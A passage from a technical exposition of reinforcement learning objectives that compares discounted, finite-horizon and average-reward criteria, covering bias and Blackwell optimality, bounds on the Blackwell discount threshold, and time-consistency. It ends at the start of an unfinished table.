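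As the discount factor γ rises, the optimal action can change and then change back. In an example by Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Another gives 0, then 6, then −8, so its discounted return is 6γ − 8γ². The second action is better when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is better when γ is below 1/4 or above 1/2. At low discount factors the reward of 6 counts for too little, and at high ones the later loss counts for enough to bring the second action's return below 1.

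The same two researchers also prove that the ranking of two policies can reverse any number of times, at discount factors chosen in advance. If a designer tries two discount factors and gets the same policy, a discount factor between them may still give a different policy.

The argument depends on a finite list of candidate policies. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, point out that the argument does not carry over directly to objectives that also account for how much the total reward varies. For these objectives, the best discounted policy usually changes over time, and there are infinitely many time-varying policies.

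### Adding a constant to every reward

In a continuing task, adding a constant c to every reward adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

to the value of every policy in every state. All the scores move by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. It also stays the same under the other two objectives, where the constant adds hc to every total up to a deadline of h and c to every long-run average. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless as well. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, use this to turn fractional rewards into whole numbers.

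In an episodic task, the agent receives the constant only until the episode ends. If that takes T steps, the addition is

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1−γ)

which depends on T. When the agent's actions affect T, a positive constant favours longer episodes, as with the robot in the maze, and a negative one favours shorter ones.

Suppose that, with γ = 0.9, an agent can end an episode at once for a reward of 5, or continue for ten steps and receive 10 on the last one. Ending is worth 5 and continuing is worth 3.87, so the agent should end the episode. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, ending is worth 6 and continuing is worth 10.39. Any constant above about 0.2 reverses the choice.

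The ranking reverses because the agent stops receiving the constant when the episode ends. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the usual way to fit an episodic task into the infinite-horizon model, which is to add a final state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always 0. If the designer adds the constant to that state's reward too, the two options are worth 15 and 13.87, and the original ranking returns.

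If the process has a constant chance of stopping at each step, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Every policy lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so all of them gain the same amount. But in the example with the safe and risky actions, the agent's choice affects how long the process lasts. The safe action earned 100 in total and the risky one 20. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the safe action earns 0 in total, while the risky one earns 1 per step for an average of 10 steps, or 10 in total, so the risky action becomes better.

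## Long-run average reward and its refinements

The average-reward objective scores a policy by its gain, the limit of the average reward per step as the number of steps grows. It does not discount later rewards.

### The share of time in each state

With finitely many states and a stationary policy, the expected share of time that the agent spends in each state settles down in the long run. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, define the gain through these shares:

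g = sum over all states s of d(s) · r(s)

Here d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, and r(s) is the expected reward there under the policy.

Suppose the agent can repair the machine from the earlier examples. A repair takes one step, gives no reward and makes a ruined machine good again. Maintaining still gives a reward of 2 and harvesting a reward of 3. An agent that always maintains stays in the good state, so its gain is 2. An agent that harvests whenever it can receives 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. It spends half its time in each state, so its gain is 1.5.

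When the transitions are random, the long-run share of time spent in each state can be found by equating how often the process enters the state with how often it leaves. Suppose that another machine earns a reward of 2.5 per working step, breaks down with probability 1/4 after each one, and then needs one step of repairs, which earns nothing. Each breakdown leads to one repair step, so in the long run the machine is broken for a quarter as much time as it works. The shares are therefore 4/5 and 1/5, and the gain is 4/5 × 2.5 = 2. If running the machine faster raises the reward to 3 and the breakdown probability to 1/2, the shares become 2/3 and 1/3, and the gain is still 2.

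Naik and colleagues define d(s) as the probability that the agent is in state s at a very late time. For the agent that alternates between harvests and repairs, this probability does not converge, because the machine is good on every even step and ruined on every odd one. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the average of these probabilities over time, which converges for every stationary policy in a finite problem.

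A state that the agent visits only finitely often has a share of 0, so the rewards in it do not affect the gain, however large they are.

### The optimality equation

For the repairable machine with k steps left, backward induction gives a best total of 2k + 1 from the good state and, for k ≥ 2, 2k − 1 from the ruined state. Once k reaches 2, each extra step adds 2, which is the best gain, and a good machine is worth 2 more than a ruined one.

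Suppose, then, that the best total from state s is close to kg + b(s) when k is large. Putting this into the formula for backward induction and cancelling (k − 1)g on both sides gives

g + b(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + E[b(s′)] }

This is the average-reward optimality equation. Its unknowns are the best gain g and one number b(s) for each state. The equation still holds if the same constant is added to every b(s), so b can be set to 0 in one state.

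For the repairable machine, let b(good) = 0. In the ruined state the only action is to repair, so g + b(ruined) = 0, which gives b(ruined) = −g. In the good state, g = max{2, 3 − g}. Since g is at least 2, 3 − g is at most 1, so g = 2 and b(ruined) = −2. Harvesting earns 1 more than maintaining but leaves the machine worth 2 less.

No policy can have a higher gain than the solution g. The equation implies that r(s, a) + E[b(s′)] is at most g + b(s) for every action. Adding this up over h steps gives

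E[total reward] ≤ h·g + b(first state) − E[b(last state)]

With finitely many states, the two b terms stay bounded, so dividing by h and letting h grow shows that the long-run average reward is at most g. If the agent always takes a maximising action, the inequality becomes an equality and the average reward is g. The argument also covers policies that change over time.

Without a discount factor, the update is no longer a contraction, and the solution may not be unique. Yu and Heidt (2026) point out in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that solutions for b can differ by more than a constant. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 3 for each step it stays at either of two sites and 0 for moving to the other. Then g = 3, and the equation holds whenever the two sites' b values are at most 3 apart.

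### Whether a mistake can be undone

The equation has a single g for all states, so it has no solution for the original machine, which the agent cannot repair and whose best gain is 2 from the good state and 0 from the ruined one. In the ruined state the equation becomes g + b(ruined) = b(ruined), so g = 0. In the good state it then requires b(good) to be at least 2 + b(good), which is impossible.

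Whether this happens depends on how the states are connected. Under a given policy, a state is recurrent if an agent that starts there is certain to return, and transient otherwise. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives an equivalent test: a state is recurrent if the expected number of visits to it is infinite, and transient if that number is finite. The agent eventually leaves the transient states for good and enters a recurrent class, a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves.

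An environment is unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, and multichain if some policy has two or more. (Some authors use "multichain" for any environment without restrictions.) It is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. An environment can have either property without the other:

| Environment | Unichain | Communicating | Best gain |
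|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with repairs | yes | yes | 2 from either state |
| Two sites that pay 1 and 3 per step | no | yes | 3 from either site |
| Space probe that cannot return to Earth and always ends in the same orbit | yes | no | the same from every state |
| Machine without repairs | no | no | 2 if good, 0 if ruined |

At the two sites, an agent that always stays put has a gain of 1 or 3, depending on where it starts. The best policy moves to the second site, so the best gain doesn't depend on the start. The probe can never return to its launch pad, but every route leads to the same orbit, so a bad route loses it only a finite amount of reward. Both environments are weakly communicating, which means that the agent can travel freely among all the states except, possibly, some that are transient under every policy. In any such environment, the best gain is the same from every start.

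Yu and Heidt explain that an agent in a weakly communicating environment can always recover from its mistakes by following a better policy, while in other environments a single action can commit it to a lower average reward forever. Their examples are a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up, and one that damages its own parts on a risky route. They argue that practically any real system with irrevocable decisions is not weakly communicating.

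To solve such problems, theorists give every state its own g and use two equations. The first is

g(s) = max over actions a of E[g(s′)]

The second equation is the earlier one with g(s) in place of g, and its maximum is taken only over actions that attain the maximum in the first. For the machine without repairs, the second equation gives g(ruined) = 0. Maintaining forever earns 2 per step, so g(good) is above 0, and harvesting would lower the achievable gain. The first equation therefore rules out harvesting, and the second gives g(good) = 2. The restriction matters because b = 0 in both states is a valid solution here, and with those values the right-hand side of the second equation would be 3 for harvesting and 2 for maintaining.

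Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, describe the two equations as the tasks of steering towards the best region and doing well once inside it. They also show that an agent can make only a limited number of irreversible mistakes on average. The owner of the unrepairable machine, for example, can make the mistake only once. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every action that lowers the best attainable gain lowers it by at least Δ on average, then no policy can take more than 1/Δ such actions in expectation. This is because the best attainable gain starts at 1 or less, can't rise on average, and can't fall below 0.

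If the region the agent ends up in is random, the agent's gain is the average of the regions' gains, weighted by the probability of ending up in each. Suppose that an action leads with probability 0.6 to a region where the reward is 10 per step, and otherwise to one where it is 0. The action's gain is 6, although every run averages either 10 or 0. The average-reward objective ranks this action above one that guarantees 5 per step forever.

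### What the average leaves out

On the repairable machine, harvesting and then repairing earns 3 over two steps, while maintaining earns 4. An agent that alternates between harvesting and repairing for a million steps and then maintains forever earns 500,000 less in total than one that always maintains, but its gain is still 2.

An agent can make infinitely many mistakes without lowering its gain if the mistakes become rare enough. An agent that harvests on steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on loses 1 each time, for a total of 12 after a trillion steps. Its total loss grows without bound, but its loss per step shrinks to zero, so its gain is also 2. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the gain "often too asymptotic" as a measure of performance.

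The gain is least informative in a task that ends, because every policy that eventually reaches the zero-reward final state has a gain of 0. A robot that receives a reward of −1 per step in a maze has the same gain whether it gets out in 10 steps or 10,000. The gain distinguishes these policies only from one that may stay in the maze forever. If all policies are certain to end the task, they all have the same gain.

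Dewanto and Gallagher suggest modelling the restart instead. A reset step with no reward takes the agent from the end of one episode to the start of the next, so the states recur and the gain becomes informative. On two episodic tasks, this version reached the same final performance as maximising the total reward, but faster.

However, the conversion can change the objective. With restarts, the gain is the expected reward per episode divided by the expected episode length, including the reset. Suppose the reset takes one step, and one policy earns 10 in 10 steps while another earns 12 in 20. The second has the higher total, but the first has the higher gain, at 10/11 compared with 12/21. The two objectives agree when every step carries the same penalty and the only other reward is a fixed positive reward for finishing, because a shorter episode is then better under both.

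### Breaking ties with the bias

The bias of a policy from state s is the total by which its expected rewards exceed or fall short of its gain:

b(s) = lim (h → ∞) of E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + … + (rₕ₋₁ − g)]

If this running total keeps oscillating, its long-run average takes the place of the limit.

In the three-branch problem, the agent earns nothing for 6 steps on branch C, where the gain is 11, so the bias is −66. On branch B, the bias is −50. Over a long run of h steps, the total reward from state s is close to hg + b(s), where g is the gain and b(s) is the bias. Branch C's bias is 16 lower than B's, but its gain is 1 higher, so the two tie at a deadline of 16 steps.

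A policy is bias optimal if it has the best gain and, among all policies with that gain, the highest bias from every state. Suppose that harvesting the repairable machine gives a reward of 4. Always harvesting then brings 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, so its gain is 2, the same as for always maintaining. The optimality equation doesn't separate the two policies either, because harvesting now brings 2 more than maintaining but leaves a machine worth 2 less. From the good state, always maintaining has a bias of 0. For always harvesting, the running total of reward minus gain goes 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, which averages 1, so always harvesting is bias optimal.

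Dewanto and Gallagher state that the gain is the strictest criterion when every state is recurrent under every policy, because there are then no transient rewards to miss. This holds if only one policy has the best gain, but it can fail when policies tie. For the machine that breaks down at random, both states are recurrent and the gain is 2 at either speed. From the working state, the bias is 0.4 at normal speed and 0.67 at high speed. The high-speed policy also has the higher discounted total at every discount factor below 1. It earns 3 instead of 2.5 on the first step, and the long-run average doesn't reflect this difference.

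Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, give a two-state example in which every policy has a gain of −1, and discounting selects the bias-optimal policy only if γ is above 10/11. The following rewards produce the same result. In the first state, the agent can either receive 10 and move to the second state, or receive 5 and move there with probability 1/2. In the second state, it receives −1 per step forever. Both actions yield an average total of 10 before the agent leaves the first state, but repeating the second action delays the negative rewards by one step on average. The second action therefore has the higher bias, 12 compared with 11, but when γ is below 10/11, getting the 10 sooner matters more than delaying the negative rewards.

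In a task that always ends in a zero-reward state, the gain is 0 and the bias is the expected total reward, so the robot that leaves the maze in 10 steps has a higher bias than the one that needs 10,000.

### From the bias to Blackwell optimality

Policies can tie on the bias too. In their comparison of average and discounted reward, Dewanto and Gallagher give an example with three states, the last of which pays 0 forever. Two policies, blue and red, each collect a total of 2 from the start, but at different times. Rewards consistent with their description would be 2 on the first step for blue, and 1 on each of the first two steps for red. Both policies have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2, but blue has the higher discounted total for every discount factor γ below 1, since 2 is more than 1 + γ.

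The discounted total shows how the criteria are related. For a stationary policy it equals

v(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + b(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

As γ approaches 1, the gain term dominates. If two policies have the same gain, the comparison depends on their bias, and if that is also the same, on the remainder.

In 1969 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott turned this into a series of criteria, one for each whole number n from −1 upwards. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state s,

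lim (γ → 1) of [v(π*, s) − v(π, s)] / (1−γ)ⁿ ≥ 0

where v is the discounted total. For n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. For positive n, it divides by a number close to 0, which magnifies small differences. As *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) sets out, (−1)-discount optimality is the same as gain optimality and 0-discount optimality is the same as bias optimality. A policy that meets the criterion for one n also meets it for every smaller n.

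*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) had already treated the undiscounted problem as a limit of discounted ones. A policy is now called Blackwell optimal if, for some discount factor below 1, it is optimal from every state at that discount factor and at every higher one below 1. This is equivalent to being n-discount optimal for every n.

With finitely many states and actions, a stationary policy of this kind always exists, because some stationary policy is optimal throughout the last interval of discount factors, which extends up to 1. In the three-branch problem, the policy is to choose branch C, and for the taxi driver it is to use the cab stand in all three towns. Pitera and Stettner add that such a policy has the best long-run average reward.

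The criteria differ in how far a policy may fall short of the best discounted total as γ approaches 1:

| Policy, compared with the best one | Shortfall | As γ approaches 1 | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch B, compared with C | (11γ⁶ − 10γ⁵)/(1−γ) | grows without limit | none |
| Always maintain when a harvest pays 4 | 2/(1+γ) | approaches 1 | gain |
| Red, compared with blue | 1 − γ | approaches 0 | gain, bias |
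| Blue | 0 | stays at 0 | all, including Blackwell |

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) defines bias optimality directly as a shortfall that goes to zero from every state as the discount factor approaches 1. Red meets this condition, but it has a shortfall at every discount factor below 1, so it is not Blackwell optimal.

The criterion for n = 1 ranks blue above red because the agent waits less for its rewards. Boone and Tuynman define the score it compares as minus the sum, over time, of the biases of the states that the agent passes through. In this example, the bias of a state is the reward still to come. With blue, 2 is still to come at the start and nothing after that, which gives −2. With red, 2 is still to come at the start and 1 a step later, which gives −3.

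Veinott showed that in a problem with N states, N-discount optimality is equivalent to Blackwell optimality, so later criteria in the series add nothing. Dewanto and Gallagher note that n = N − 2 is enough in unichain problems. Their three-state example needs n = 1, so it reaches this limit.

A stricter criterion only breaks ties, so any advantage in gain still outweighs any finite loss. Dewanto and Gallagher believe that a designer always wants the strictest criterion, but it can select a policy that the designer would object to. Suppose that the three-branch problem had a branch D that paid nothing for a million steps and then 11.001 per step forever. Branch D would have the highest gain, so it would be the only bias-optimal and Blackwell-optimal choice, but its total would not catch up with branch C's for about 11 billion steps. A designer who objects to the million empty steps needs a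 deadline or a discount factor, because every criterion in Veinott's series would select branch D.

The optimal policy can also depend on exact ties. If a harvest of the repairable machine pays 4, always harvesting is Blackwell optimal. If it pays 3.99, always harvesting has a gain of 1.995, and always maintaining is better under all of these criteria. An agent that estimates the payment from noisy rewards can never rule out a value slightly below 4.

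Boone and Tuynman examine this difficulty in communicating environments. For each of gain, bias and Blackwell optimality, they construct an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to zero as it collects data. But for all three criteria, an algorithm can stop and guarantee its answer at any chosen confidence level only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equation. In the machine example, both policies satisfy the equation when a harvest pays exactly 4, so no algorithm can stop with such a guarantee. A wrong guess loses little reward near this value. Maintaining when the payment is 4 loses 1 in total, and harvesting when it is 3.99 loses 0.005 per step.

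## When discounted and average reward favour the same behaviour

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the best discounted policy also has the best long-run average reward if the discount factor is high enough. How high it must be depends on the gains and biases of the competing policies. With a low discount factor, the best discounted policy may have a poor long-run average, as branch A does in the three-branch problem.

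### Gain, bias and a remainder

Take a stationary policy whose gain from the starting state is g, and write each reward as g plus its deviation from g. The discounted total then splits into two sums:

v = (g + γg + γ²g + …) + E[(r₀ − g) + γ(r₁ − g) + γ²(r₂ − g) + …]

The first sum is g/(1−γ). In the second sum, every weight approaches 1 as γ approaches 1, so the sum approaches the plain total of the deviations, which is the bias b. (Classical theorems on infinite series justify this step, even when the running total of the deviations keeps oscillating.) Therefore

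v = g/(1−γ) + b + e(γ)

where the remainder e(γ) vanishes as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to Blackwell's 1962 paper. The remainder is itself a series in powers of the interest rate (1−γ)/γ, and Veinott's criteria compare the coefficients of two policies one after another.

If two policies differ in gain, the gap between their first terms grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the other terms stay bounded. The policy with the higher gain therefore has the higher discounted value once γ is close enough to 1, however low its bias.

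In a problem without randomness, we can say how soon this happens, because every stationary policy that picks a single action in each state eventually repeats a cycle of states. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) uses this to bound b + e(γ), which is everything except the gain term. With n states and rewards of at most W in absolute value, the absolute value of b + e(γ) is at most 4nW. The rewards' deviations from their average cancel over each full cycle, so only the path to the cycle and the timing of rewards within it contribute.

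If the rewards are also whole numbers, two different gains differ by at least 1/n², because each is the average over a cycle of at most n steps. Discounting must therefore favour the policy with the higher gain once 1/(1−γ) exceeds 8nW × n², or 8Wn³. Allamigeon and colleagues credit this bound to a 1996 paper by Zwick and Paterson.

### The switch between branches B and C

Branch B has a gain of 10 and a bias of −50, and branch C has a gain of 11 and a bias of −66. Ignoring the remainder, C's advantage over B is 1/(1−γ) − 16. This is zero at γ = 15/16 (about 0.94), whereas the exact switching point is 10/11 (about 0.91).

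| Discount factor | 1/(1−γ) | Estimated advantage of C | Exact advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/11 | 11 | −5 | 0 |
| 15/16 | 16 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 84 | 84.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 984 | 984.1 |

The estimate is too low because the bias counts the rewards missed at the start at full value, while discounting reduces them. Branch C misses more reward than branch B, so discounting reduces its loss by more.

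With a finite horizon, the same gains and biases give a tie at exactly 16 steps. The result is exact because, once both branches have started to yield reward, each branch's total is its gain times the number of steps, plus its bias.

The effective horizon also follows from the two formulas. The total is about hg + b with a deadline and about g/(1−γ) + b with discounting, so 1/(1−γ) corresponds to h. This rule of thumb is accurate when the remainders are small compared with the differences between policies. The remainders are not small enough near the switch from B to C, so the effective horizon there is 11 steps rather than 16.

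### A last crossing below 1

The argument from the gain does not rank policies with equal gains, which may still differ in bias or in later terms. Discounting also distinguishes these policies when the discount factor is close enough to 1. Each policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal at every discount factor or cross at only finitely many. With finitely many policies to compare, there is a last crossing below 1. No ranking changes between that crossing and 1, so a policy that is optimal anywhere in that range is optimal throughout it. The Blackwell threshold is at or below this last crossing.

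Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that researchers often confuse this threshold with a lower one, the discount factor from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. To illustrate the difference, they add a third action to their example, in which one action gives an immediate reward of 1 and the other gives rewards of 0, 6 and −8 in turn. The third action gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9.

The immediate reward of 1 is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 upwards, and it alone is Blackwell optimal. But the third action is also worth exactly 1 at γ = 3/4, so an algorithm run at that discount factor may return it. The Blackwell threshold is therefore 3/4. (All three actions have a gain of 0, so the average-reward objective would accept any of them.)

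### No discount factor is safe everywhere

Suppose an agent can earn 10 per step from now on, or earn nothing for n steps and then 11 per step forever. Average reward favours the second option for any n, but discounted reward favours it only when γⁿ > 10/11. The discount factor must therefore exceed about 0.99905 for a delay of 100 steps, and about 0.99999 for 10,000 steps. For any fixed discount factor below 1, a long enough delay makes the discounted objective favour the first option. An agent that has never gone beyond the first 99 steps of a 100-step delay cannot tell whether 11 or 0 follows, so it cannot work out the threshold from its experience.

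Knowing the number of states would not be enough to choose a γ at which the two objectives agree, either. If giving up 1 unit of reward once raises every later reward by ε, doing so is worthwhile under discounting only when γ exceeds 1/(1+ε). This threshold is about 0.999 for ε = 0.001, and it moves closer to 1 as ε shrinks, even if the number of states stays the same.

The same problem affects agents that account for their own uncertainty when they plan. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards. Hutter points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for any fixed discount factor below 1, even the policy that is optimal given the agent's prior beliefs can settle permanently on an inferior arm. This happens once the expected discounted gain from further experiments is smaller than the reward the agent expects to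 give up by running them.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

A general bound requires a limit on how finely rewards and probabilities can vary. Allamigeon and colleagues assume n states, integer rewards of absolute value at most W, and transition probabilities that are fractions with a common denominator M. They work with the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. The effective horizon is 1/ρ + 1.

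Their proof turns the comparison of two policies into a polynomial in ρ with integer coefficients. The policies tie where the polynomial is zero, so the proof needs a lower bound on its positive roots. By a bound due to Cauchy, if no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, every positive root is at least 1/(2H). The lowest-order nonzero term has a coefficient of at least 1 in absolute value, so near ρ = 0 the other terms are too small to cancel it.

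For branches B and C, the polynomial 1 − 10ρ has its root at ρ = 1/10, which corresponds to γ = 10/11. Cauchy's bound guarantees only that the root is at least 1/20, so a designer who relied on it would choose a discount factor above 20/21, or about 0.952.

Earlier proofs compared every pair of policies. Allamigeon and colleagues show that it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, because a policy that no single change improves is already optimal. This keeps the degree of the polynomials to n − 1, compared with 2n − 1 in the earlier general bounds, and makes the coefficients much smaller. The result is

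1/ρ ≤ 4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · (the largest binomial coefficient in row n + 1 of Pascal's triangle)

The binomial coefficient is at most 2ⁿ⁺¹, so for fixed M and W the bound grows exponentially in n, with an exponent proportional to n.

Some problems come close to this limit. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that works like a combination lock. The agent can leave the lock alone and receive 0 forever, or accept a negative reward to make an attempt. An attempt has n − 1 stages, each of which succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If every stage succeeds, the agent receives 1 per step forever. With 7 states and M = 10, the agent needs a million attempts on average. Trying has a gain of 1 and leaving the lock alone has a gain of 0, but if each attempt carries a reward of −1, discounting favours trying only when the effective horizon exceeds about a million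 steps.

The lock also shows how far the bounds have improved. Grand-Clément and Petrik presented theirs as the first to need no assumption about how the states are connected, although Allamigeon and colleagues credit Andersson and Miltersen with a bound for games in 2009. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz published a tighter one in 2026. For the lock with 7 states, the formulas give the following effective horizons:

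| Source of the bound | Power of M in the bound | Effective horizon for the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Andersson and Miltersen | 2n² | about 10¹¹⁰ |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 4n² − 2n | about 10²⁷⁴ |
| Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz | 2n − 1 | about 10²⁰ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | n − 1 | about 280 million |
| Actual threshold | n − 1 | about 1 million |

The newest bound and the lock have the same power of M, so no general bound can have a lower one. Whether the binomial coefficient is also necessary remains open.

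Problems without randomness have M = 1, and the lock then loses its difficulty because every attempt succeeds. For fixed W, the newest upper bound on the effective horizon is of order exp(c√n log n), where c is a constant. The hardest known examples reach about exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)), with a different constant, so a gap remains. (The paper's introduction gives the √n order as the worst case for earlier bounds in general. The theorems support it only for problems without randomness and with fixed W. With random transitions, M = 2 and W = 1, the lock already needs an effective horizon of about 2ⁿ⁻¹.)

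In deterministic problems, these high thresholds come from ties in gain. An effective horizon of order Wn³ is enough to find a policy with the best gain, as shown earlier, and only comparisons between policies with equal gain can require more. In stochastic problems, finding a policy with the best gain can be as hard as finding a Blackwell-optimal one, because trying the lock and leaving it alone differ in gain.

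### The price of a safe discount factor

A designer who knows n, W and M could choose a discount factor above the bound and run any standard discounted algorithm. The resulting policy would be Blackwell optimal and so have the best average reward. But the guaranteed running time of common methods grows at least in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods for unknown environments whose requirements grow with the cube of the horizon. For the lock, raising the effective horizon from a million to 280 million steps multiplies these bounds by about 280 and 22 million respectively.

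The older bounds are unusable in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which would round a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to 1 and so remove the discounting.

Linear programming avoids much of this computation. Its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write the discount factor, which grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to compute Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time. However, the method requires a complete model of the environment, and a designer who has one can also compute an average-optimal policy directly by linear programming. The reduction to discounting is therefore least helpful to a learning agent, which has no model and needs more experience when the effective horizon is long.

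The worst cases may also be rare. The taxi driver's policy stops changing at a discount factor of 0.79 and the three-branch choice at 0.91, far below any general bound. Asadi and colleagues study the effect of adding small random amounts to the rewards of a two-player game without random moves. The threshold can be very high only when there is a near-tie, and near-ties are rare once this noise is added. Suppose the noise on each reward is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, and the positions before and after a given move have the same best average reward. The probability that the move loses more than zero but less than 0.001 is then at most 2%.

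The algorithm starts with a low discount factor and raises it in stages, and its expected running time is polynomial. Rare near-ties can still make the average effective horizon enormous, so the proof caps it at the number of strategies. The result does not extend in general to problems with random transitions, because an earlier paper, from 2023, showed that policy iteration, the standard method the algorithm builds on, can take more than polynomial time on such problems even with noise.

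### Arbitrary reward streams

Outside finite Markov problems, the values need not be ratios of polynomials, and even the long-run average may not exist. Hutter therefore starts from any bounded stream of rewards r₁, r₂, … and any positive weights w₁, w₂, … that never increase and have a finite sum. The usual weights γᵏ are one case. The discounted value at step k is the weighted average of the rewards from then on:

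Vₖ = (wₖrₖ + wₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …) / (wₖ + wₖ₊₁ + …)

He proves that if Vₖ converges as k grows, and the average of the first m rewards converges as m grows, then the two limits are equal. This holds however the environment produces the rewards.

The theorem compares two scores for one stream and does not imply that the two objectives choose the same stream. Both limits are 10 on branch B and 11 on branch C, at every positive discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.9 still chooses B at the start, because its choice depends on the steps without reward, which do not affect the limits. The theorem also keeps the weights fixed as time passes, whereas in the Blackwell argument γ approaches 1.

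One of the limits can exist without the other. On the repairable machine, an agent that always harvests receives rewards of 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, so its average reward converges to 1.5. With γ = 0.9, Vₖ has no limit because it alternates forever between about 1.58 before a harvest and 1.42 before a repair.

A higher discount factor makes these swings smaller, but no fixed discount factor keeps them small for a stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average approaches 1/2 because each run becomes short compared with everything before it. But the runs eventually become much longer than any fixed effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, Vₖ is above 0.99 at the start of a run of 51 ones and below 0.01 at the start of a run of 50 zeros.

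Whether discounted and average reward favour the same behaviour depends on how fast the horizon grows with the agent's age. Hutter measures the horizon at step k by the sum of all weights from k onwards, divided by wₖ. For the weights γᵏ, this equals the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), at every step.

| Weight at step k | Horizon at step k | If the average settles, must Vₖ? | If Vₖ settles, must the average? |
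|---|---|---|---|
| γᵏ | 1/(1−γ) | no | yes |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k + 1 | yes | yes |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k ln k | yes | no |

If the horizon grows at least in proportion to k and the average converges, the horizon eventually spans many runs, so Vₖ converges too. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to k, the average converges whenever Vₖ does. Neither condition can be weakened, because Hutter proves that for any non-increasing weights that violate one of them, the corresponding implication fails for some reward stream.

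The last implication in the table fails for a reward stream that alternates between runs of ones and runs of zeros, with run lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each run is longer than all the earlier ones together, so the running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. With the weights 1/(k ln² k), the horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more runs, so Vₖ converges to 1/2.

The weights must also never increase. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the weights are zero on every step with reward 1, the discounted value is always 0, while the average reward is 1/2.

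### A limiting policy that earns nothing

Even when the best discounted score approaches the highest possible value, the policies that achieve it can approach a useless one. This happens to the agent from the opening section that receives a single reward of (k−1)/k if it first takes action b on step k. The discounted value of that plan is γᵏ⁻¹(k−1)/k. Waiting one more step multiplies this value by γk²/(k²−1), so waiting is better whenever γ exceeds 1 − 1/k². As γ approaches 1, the agent therefore waits longer and longer, and its policies approach one that never takes b and receives no reward.

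At γ = 0.99, the agent does best by taking b on step 10 or step 11, for a discounted value of 0.82. At γ = 0.9999, it does best by taking b on step 100 or step 101, for a value of 0.98. As γ approaches 1, the value approaches 1 and the best step for taking b goes to infinity. The limiting policy never takes b and earns 0.

No policy here is Blackwell optimal, since acting on step k stops being best once γ exceeds 1 − 1/k², and never acting is worse than acting on any step after the first. Adding the date to the state turns the example into a Markov decision process with infinitely many states, and Pitera and Stettner note that Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist in such processes. Under the average-reward objective, all the plans tie at 0 because a single reward contributes nothing to a long-run average. In a finite problem, the best policy stops changing once γ passes the Blackwell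 threshold, so the limiting policy is already optimal at a discount factor below 1, but in this example the best step to act on keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

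## Whether an agent keeps to its own plan

In the last example, an agent with a fixed discount factor may plan a long wait before taking b, and it still prefers to take b when the chosen step arrives. Under some other objectives, an agent can make the best plan available, meet no surprises, and later find that a different plan scores higher.

An objective is time-consistent if the plan that is best now is still best whenever the agent reconsiders it. A plan includes a response to every random event, so an agent that repairs a breakdown as planned is not changing its plan. The idea goes back to Strotz (1955), who concluded in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that people who are free to reconsider a consumption plan will generally not stick to it.

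An objective with a fixed deadline is time-consistent because the remaining rewards still count in full until the same date. Geometric discounting, with weights γᵗ, is also time-consistent because each passing step divides the weights of all future rewards by γ, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

An agent that maximizes reward over a moving window may not keep to its own plan. It counts only the next H rewards, so at each step it starts counting a reward it previously ignored. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + κ × delay) for some positive constant κ, can also make an agent depart from its plan, because the ratio between two rewards' weights changes as they come closer.

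### A growing prize

Suppose an agent can take a prize once, on any step. The prize is worth t + 1 on step t, counting from step 0, and every other reward is 0.

| Objective | Best plan at step 0 | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
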